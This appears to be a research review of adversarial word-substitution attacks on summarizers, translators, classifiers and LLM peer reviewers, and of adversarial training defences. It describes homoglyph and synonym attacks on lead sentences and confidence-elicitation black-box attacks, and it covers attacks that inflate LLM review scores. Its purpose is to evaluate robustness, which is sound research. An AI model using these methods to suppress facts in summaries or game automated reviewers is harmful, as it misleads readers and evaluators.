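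Michel and colleagues tested how much the choice of substitutes matters when training translation models. For a sentence x, its reference translation y and an altered sentence x̂, they minimized

$$\mathcal{L}'=-(1-\alpha)\log P(y\mid x)-\alpha\log P(y\mid\hat{x})$$

With α = 1, the model trained only on altered sentences, and with α = 0.5, it gave original and altered sentences equal weight. Each altered sentence had three substitutions, chosen either from the whole vocabulary or by swapping adjacent letters within words. The victim was the word-based LSTM from their earlier tests, translating Czech, German and French into English:

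| Training | Clean chrF: Czech / German / French | Damage from letter swaps: Czech / German / French |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.21 / 49.30 / 55.67 | 24.11 / 24.94 / 23.60 |
| Whole vocabulary, α = 1 | 41.38 / 46.15 / 53.39 | 25.99 / 26.24 / 25.67 |
| Letter swaps, α = 1 | 43.74 / 48.85 / 55.60 | 16.46 / 17.19 / 15.72 |
| Whole vocabulary, α = 0.5 | 43.68 / 48.60 / 55.55 | 26.52 / 27.26 / 24.92 |
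| Letter swaps, α = 0.5 | 44.57 / 49.14 / 55.88 | 20.41 / 20.24 / 16.08 |

Training only on substitutes from the whole vocabulary lowered clean scores by 2.3 to 3.2 points and made the models slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. Training only on letter swaps lowered clean scores by less than half a point and reduced the damage from such swaps by about a third.

The clean scores probably fell because many of the training pairs were wrong. If the French word for "building" replaces the word for "why" in a source sentence, the model learns to translate "building" as "why". Including the original sentences largely prevented the loss, but the models still gained no protection against letter swaps.

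Michel and colleagues tested the trained models only against letter swaps. Training on substitutes from the whole vocabulary might have protected against other substitutes of that kind, but they did not test this. They also did not train on substitutes from a word's ten nearest neighbours, which would most resemble a synonym attack.

Letter swaps may also be unusually easy to defend against in a word-based model, because they all produce the same unknown token, and learning to handle that token would protect against all of them. The benefit might be smaller for BART, which splits words into pieces.

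These results are a reason to keep candidate sets small and accurate when training summarizers. A wrong substitute does harm only if the summary depends on the word, and SummAttacker chooses the word the decoder attends to most. A large K therefore risks creating many training pairs whose summaries no longer match the documents.

### Changing vectors instead of words

One way to avoid poor substitutes is not to replace any words. In AdvSumm, Gupta and colleagues change the vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder. If e is the encoder's output and L the loss for the reference summary, the altered output is

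$$e'=e+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

This moves every number in e by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The model then trains to write the same reference summary from e′. There is no candidate set or word budget, and ε alone controls the size of the change.

The aim was to reduce bias. Gupta and colleagues did not test AdvSumm against synonym attacks, but they did use the articles with changed names:

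| Model | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | ROUGE-1 on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61% | 13.41% | 43.45 |
| BART, trained on back-translations | 3.96% | 8.69% | 41.91 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.76% | 4.42% | 40.02 |

AdvSumm reduced the error rate by more than two-thirds, but ROUGE-1 fell by 3.43 points, or 7.9%. That is a considerable drop, although Gupta and colleagues describe the method as not compromising summary quality. With Flan-T5, a different summarizer, the error rate was already low and fell from 0.76% to 0.72%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 39.99 to 37.86.

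They also tried to make summaries of political news more neutral, measuring bias by adding up scores for emotionally charged words. For Flan-T5, a larger ε lowered both this total and the quality of the summaries:

| ε | Emotional-word score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| 0.001 | 2.75 | 44.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 41.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 14.52 |

The emotional score is a sum, so a shorter summary can score lower without being more neutral. At ε = 0.1, the summaries had lost most of their overlap with the references, so their low emotional scores are not an improvement.

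The summaries could also still be wrong. One reported that a gunman who killed two people in a Texas church had also wounded three others, a detail that was not in the source article.

FRSUM, the training method in the other paper by Wu and colleagues, also shifts the encoder's output but targets factual errors directly. With the output shifted, FRSUM penalizes the model for preferring a wrong name or number from the document to the correct one. In 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries by the T5 model, it reduced these errors from 27.5 to 14, averaged over two annotators. On XSum, the reduction was only 17 to 20%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Wu and colleagues did not test FRSUM on documents with altered words.

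### What an attack adapted to the defence would show

DASum was trained on texts from SummAttacker and then tested on texts from SummAttacker, probably the same ones given to SSTIA. These test texts may therefore not have targeted DASum's own weaknesses.

An adapted attack would compute the attention weights and gradients on DASum itself. It should also draw candidates from a source not used in training, such as WordNet or counter-fitted vectors. If DASum still degraded less than BART under an equally tailored attack, it would have learned something general about handling synonyms. Otherwise, it would have learned mainly to handle the substitutions in its training data.

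An attack that relies only on gradients could give a misleading result. Training a model to make the same predictions for similar inputs can shrink its gradients or make them less informative, so the attack might pick harmless substitutes even though damaging ones exist. On Gigaword, researchers could rule this out by running DASum on every permitted one-word change.

Thota and Nilizadeh show that an attacker can weaken a defence by adapting to it, though they studied a different kind of defence. Theirs searches fine-tuning data for falsified summaries, starting with the 20% of examples with the greatest estimated influence on the model. When the attacker spread the falsified examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, the share the defence detected fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

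The real fall may be larger. In an earlier test on BART, the first step kept only 86% of the examples with reversed sentiment, yet Thota and Nilizadeh report that the defence detected 93%. This is possible only if the 93% excludes examples that the first step missed.

A test of DASum would also need substitutions that change the facts, as in the radiology test. If DASum's summary stayed the same after those substitutions too, its high scores under attack would partly reflect insensitivity to changes in the document.

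## Do current large language models fail in the same way?

Synonym attacks have had much less effect on chatbots than on BART and similar summarizers. In tests that Thota and Nilizadeh published in 2024, a synonym attack removed the opening of an article from about half or more of the BART summaries that had included it, but from only a few percent of the chatbots' summaries. In other tasks, newer large models still change their answers and scores after word substitutions. Some of those changes might have happened without an attack, because a model can give different outputs for the same text.

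### An attack on the opening sentences

Many summarizers rely heavily on the first sentences of a document, a tendency called lead bias. News articles usually put the most important facts first, so models trained on them learn this bias. A model summarizing several documents together may also rely more on the first one. Thota and Nilizadeh exploit both tendencies by altering only the first two or three sentences of the first document.

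To find important words, they use TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. In its usual form, the score of word w in document x is

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w,x)=f(w,x)\,\log\frac{N}{N(w)}$$

where f(w, x) is the number of times w occurs in x, N is the number of texts in the collection and N(w) is the number that contain w. A word that occurs in every text scores zero. One that occurs twice in the document but in only 10 of 1,000 texts scores 2 × log 100, or about 9.2. The attack then keeps only the high-scoring words that also appear in the model's summary, so it has to run the summarizer once but needs no access to its internals.

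The synonym attack replaces one word at a time. In the published example, "hearing" in "brought into court for a hearing" becomes "listening", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Thota and Nilizadeh do not report how many candidates they considered for each word and did not vary the number of changed words.

Two other versions of the attack delete words or replace their letters with homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letter "a". A word altered this way looks unchanged to a human reader, but the model receives a string it has rarely seen. Software can often prevent this by converting the letters back before the model reads the text, but that would not stop attacks that use synonyms, which are different words with similar meanings.

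### Results for older summarizers and three chatbots

The test used sets of news articles from a dataset called Multi-News. The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the percentage of summaries that included the opening sentences:

| Model | Unaltered | Synonyms | Deleted words | Homoglyphs |
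|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 87.4 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| T5-Small | 82.6 | 43.6 | 26.5 | 17.7 |
| PEGASUS-Large | 82.7 | 38.6 | 22.1 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.5 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 32.9 |

Thota and Nilizadeh report that inclusion fell by nearly 5% for synonyms and 12% for deletion in the chatbots. These figures roughly match the average drops of 4.3 and 12.7 percentage points across Multi-News and a second dataset, which contains scientific abstracts. On the abstracts, synonyms lowered inclusion by 2 to 6 points for the chatbots and by 38 to 42 points for the other three models.

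The chatbots still showed lead bias. When the researchers moved the first document to the end without changing a word, the chatbots included its opening sentences in only 12 to 22% of their summaries of the news articles. Something else must therefore explain their resistance to synonyms, possibly their size or their broader training, since the researchers had fine-tuned each of the other three models on only 2,000 examples.

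The gap between synonyms and homoglyphs may partly reflect which words the attack changed. TF-IDF tends to select names. These rarely have synonyms, but an attack can delete or disguise them. In the published examples, the homoglyph attack alters the surname "Weier", while the synonym attack alters "hearing".

The paper also gives no criterion for counting a sentence as present in a summary. If a chatbot recognized a disguised word and spelled it normally, a strict comparison could wrongly count the sentence as missing. However, the sentence did disappear in one printed example, from an article reporting that the Russian city of Samara had asked residents to shower in pairs to save water during the World Cup. After the attack disguised the word "save", the summary no longer mentioned the request.

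For the three older models, replacing words with synonyms lowered ROUGE-1 on Multi-News by 14 to 16%. These figures may be unreliable. A second table gives ROUGE-1 only for summaries that kept the altered sentences. All 42 of its scores for character and word changes are exactly 0.03 lower than in the main table, and all 24 scores for sentence and document changes are exactly 0.12 lower. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts. One of the scores in the second table is zero, which would mean the summaries had no words in common with their references.

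Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 work on falsified training data included newer models, such as Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 and Mistral 7B, but the average scores it reports do not show how much synonyms alone affect them. The radiology test from the first section also covers large language models but does not use synonyms.

### Attacking without gradients

Companies often offer their models only through a service that returns text, so an attacker has neither gradients nor token probabilities. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get around this by asking the model how confident it is. Their attack on classification works as follows:

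1. It asks the model for several guesses at the label, and then for its confidence in each, from "lowest" to "highest".
2. It combines these answers into an estimated probability for each label.
3. It picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors for each.
4. It keeps a substitution if the estimated probability of the current label falls, and stops when the label changes.

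The table compares its success rates with those of SSPAttack, an earlier method that sees only the predicted label:

| Model and attack | Film review sentences | News items | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, label only | 9.7% | 26.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, stated confidence | 19.7% | 30.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, label only | 14.1% | 20.0% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B, stated confidence | 17.9% | 38.3% | 39.3% |

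The two attacks also search differently, so the extra feedback may not explain the whole improvement. Successful attacks that used stated confidence took between 11 and 43 queries on average.

Some of these successful attacks may not have caused real errors. In one example, a review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and the attack changed this to "a blithely serious heed at young women". These two substitutions in a 19-word sentence changed Llama's label from positive to negative. The new wording is odd and arguably less favourable, although Formento and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

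The attack succeeded more often when it could change more words and when it had more synonyms for each word. The effect was largest on news items, which were the longest texts. Earlier tests on smaller classifiers showed the same trend, but this result does not establish how quickly a summary would get worse as these limits increase.

An attacker would first have to choose a target, such as whether the summary mentions a particular fact, and then measure how each substitution affects it, because a summary has no single label whose confidence the attacker could lower.

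Gradients are still available for models with published weights, such as Llama and Mistral. But these models are decoder-only, meaning that a single network reads the document and continues it with the summary. They lack the encoder-decoder cross-attention that SummAttacker uses to choose which word to replace. An adapted version could use the attention from each summary token to the document tokens.

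### Long documents and repeated queries

Peer review resembles summarization more than classification does, because the model reads a long document and writes about it. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four large models review machine-learning papers and score each on eight aspects from 1 to 10. The goal of the attacks was to raise the total score.

To limit the search, Lin and colleagues first had the model review the unaltered paper. They then looked for word sequences that the review shared with the paper, and allowed changes only there. This is similar to Thota and Nilizadeh's rule of changing words that appear in the summary. The word-level attacks considered at most the 50 most important words, with up to 15 candidates each. Here are the success rates and the average increases in the total score:

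| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89%, 3.8 points | 87%, 3.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 92%, 4.7 points | 89%, 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85%, 3.0 points | 71%, 2.4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 91%, 3.9 points | 90%, 4.2 points |

An attack counted as successful if it raised the total score (out of 80) by at least one point. The average increase for GPT-4o was 4.7 points, or about 0.6 per aspect.

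In the sentences they altered, TextFooler changed about 8% of the characters and BERT-Attack about 14%. If TextFooler altered 10 sentences in a paper of 300 equally long ones, it would change less than 0.3% of the text. Some of the edits also changed facts. In one example, BERT-Attack replaced "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery", although the altered sentences had an average BERTScore above 0.98.

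The written reviews changed as well as the scores. After TextFooler's substitutions, the number of negative tags, which mark criticisms, fell by an average of 0.4 to 2.1 per review. A summary could similarly omit a point it would otherwise have included. But a review depends on a judgment of quality, which can shift without a misunderstanding of the paper, so these results do not show that a summary of the same paper would contain errors.

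Long inputs could also make a summary harder to attack, since they often repeat the main facts. When the input is a set of documents, the attacker may control only one. The prompt can add protection by asking for particular information, such as the date and the number of casualties. A substitution that works with "summarize this article" may fail with more specific instructions, and an outsider usually cannot see the prompt.

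The attacks on peer review took an average of 47 to 66 queries per paper with word substitutions, and each query produced a full set of scores. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the output. An attack that tries many versions and keeps the best score can therefore succeed partly by luck. If a harmless change has a probability q of raising the total by at least one point, the chance that this happens at least once in T independent attempts is

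$$1-(1-q)^T$$

With q = 0.1 and T = 15, this is 79%, within the range of reported success rates. The real value of q is unknown and could be much lower.

Lin and colleagues used a statistical test to compare scores before and after the attack and concluded that random variation does not explain the increase. But the attack selects versions because their scores are high, so the test could find a significant increase even if the substitutions had no effect.

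Very different attacks also had similar success rates. DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, changed less than 1% of the characters in the altered sentences and succeeded in 81 to 91% of cases. StyleAdv, which rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible, succeeded in 82 to 92%. These models may be sensitive to almost any change, or repeated scoring may explain part of the attacks' success.

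### How much does the output vary without an attack?

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) provide some incidental evidence in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They altered questions to lower the confidence that Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 stated in their answers. On average, an attack based on TextFooler lowered this confidence by 5.8 percentage points. It affected 29.3% of the questions, and the models changed 22.2% of their originally correct answers.

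The study tested four attacks and reports the models' confidence on unaltered questions separately for each. With the settings meant to remove randomness, Llama's averages were identical all four times, but GPT-3.5's varied. On one set of questions, where the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its average confidence before any attack ranged from 90.3 to 92.2. The attack based on TextFooler lowered it from 90.7 to 90.1, which is less than the difference between the unaltered runs.

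Adding randomness on purpose made the attack appear more successful. When Llama reasoned step by step and answered once, the attack lowered Llama's confidence on 3.0%, 9.5% and 28.5% of the questions in the three datasets. When Obadinma and Zhu sampled several answers and averaged the confidence, the figures rose to 23.0%, 32.0% and 74.0%. Averaging can show small drops that a single answer would not, so randomness may not explain the whole increase.

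Summaries leave even more room for variation, because a model can choose different facts as well as different words. Suppose a chatbot mentions a fact in 93% of its summaries of an unaltered article. If an attacker tries 20 harmless substitutions and stops when the fact disappears, the formula above gives a success rate of 77%. If the attacker tried only one, the rate would be 7% and the same summarizer would appear robust.

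Even without such a search, chance can explain a small effect. Thota and Nilizadeh tested the chatbots on 2,000 samples from Multi-News. If the summaries before and after the attack were independent, the standard error of the difference in inclusion for Claude would be about 0.9 points. Claude's drop of 1.2 points after synonym replacement could then be due to chance, but the drops of more than five points for GPT-3.5 and Gemini would be too large to explain that way.

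A test should therefore start by generating several summaries of each unaltered document with the attack's prompt and settings. The differences between these summaries, in ROUGE and in the facts they include, are the baseline. After the attack has chosen its altered document, the researchers should discard the outputs from the search and generate as many new summaries of that document as they did of the original. If a fact appears in nine of ten summaries of the original and eight of ten summaries of the altered version, the attack may have had no effect. A drop from nine to two is unlikely to be due to chance.
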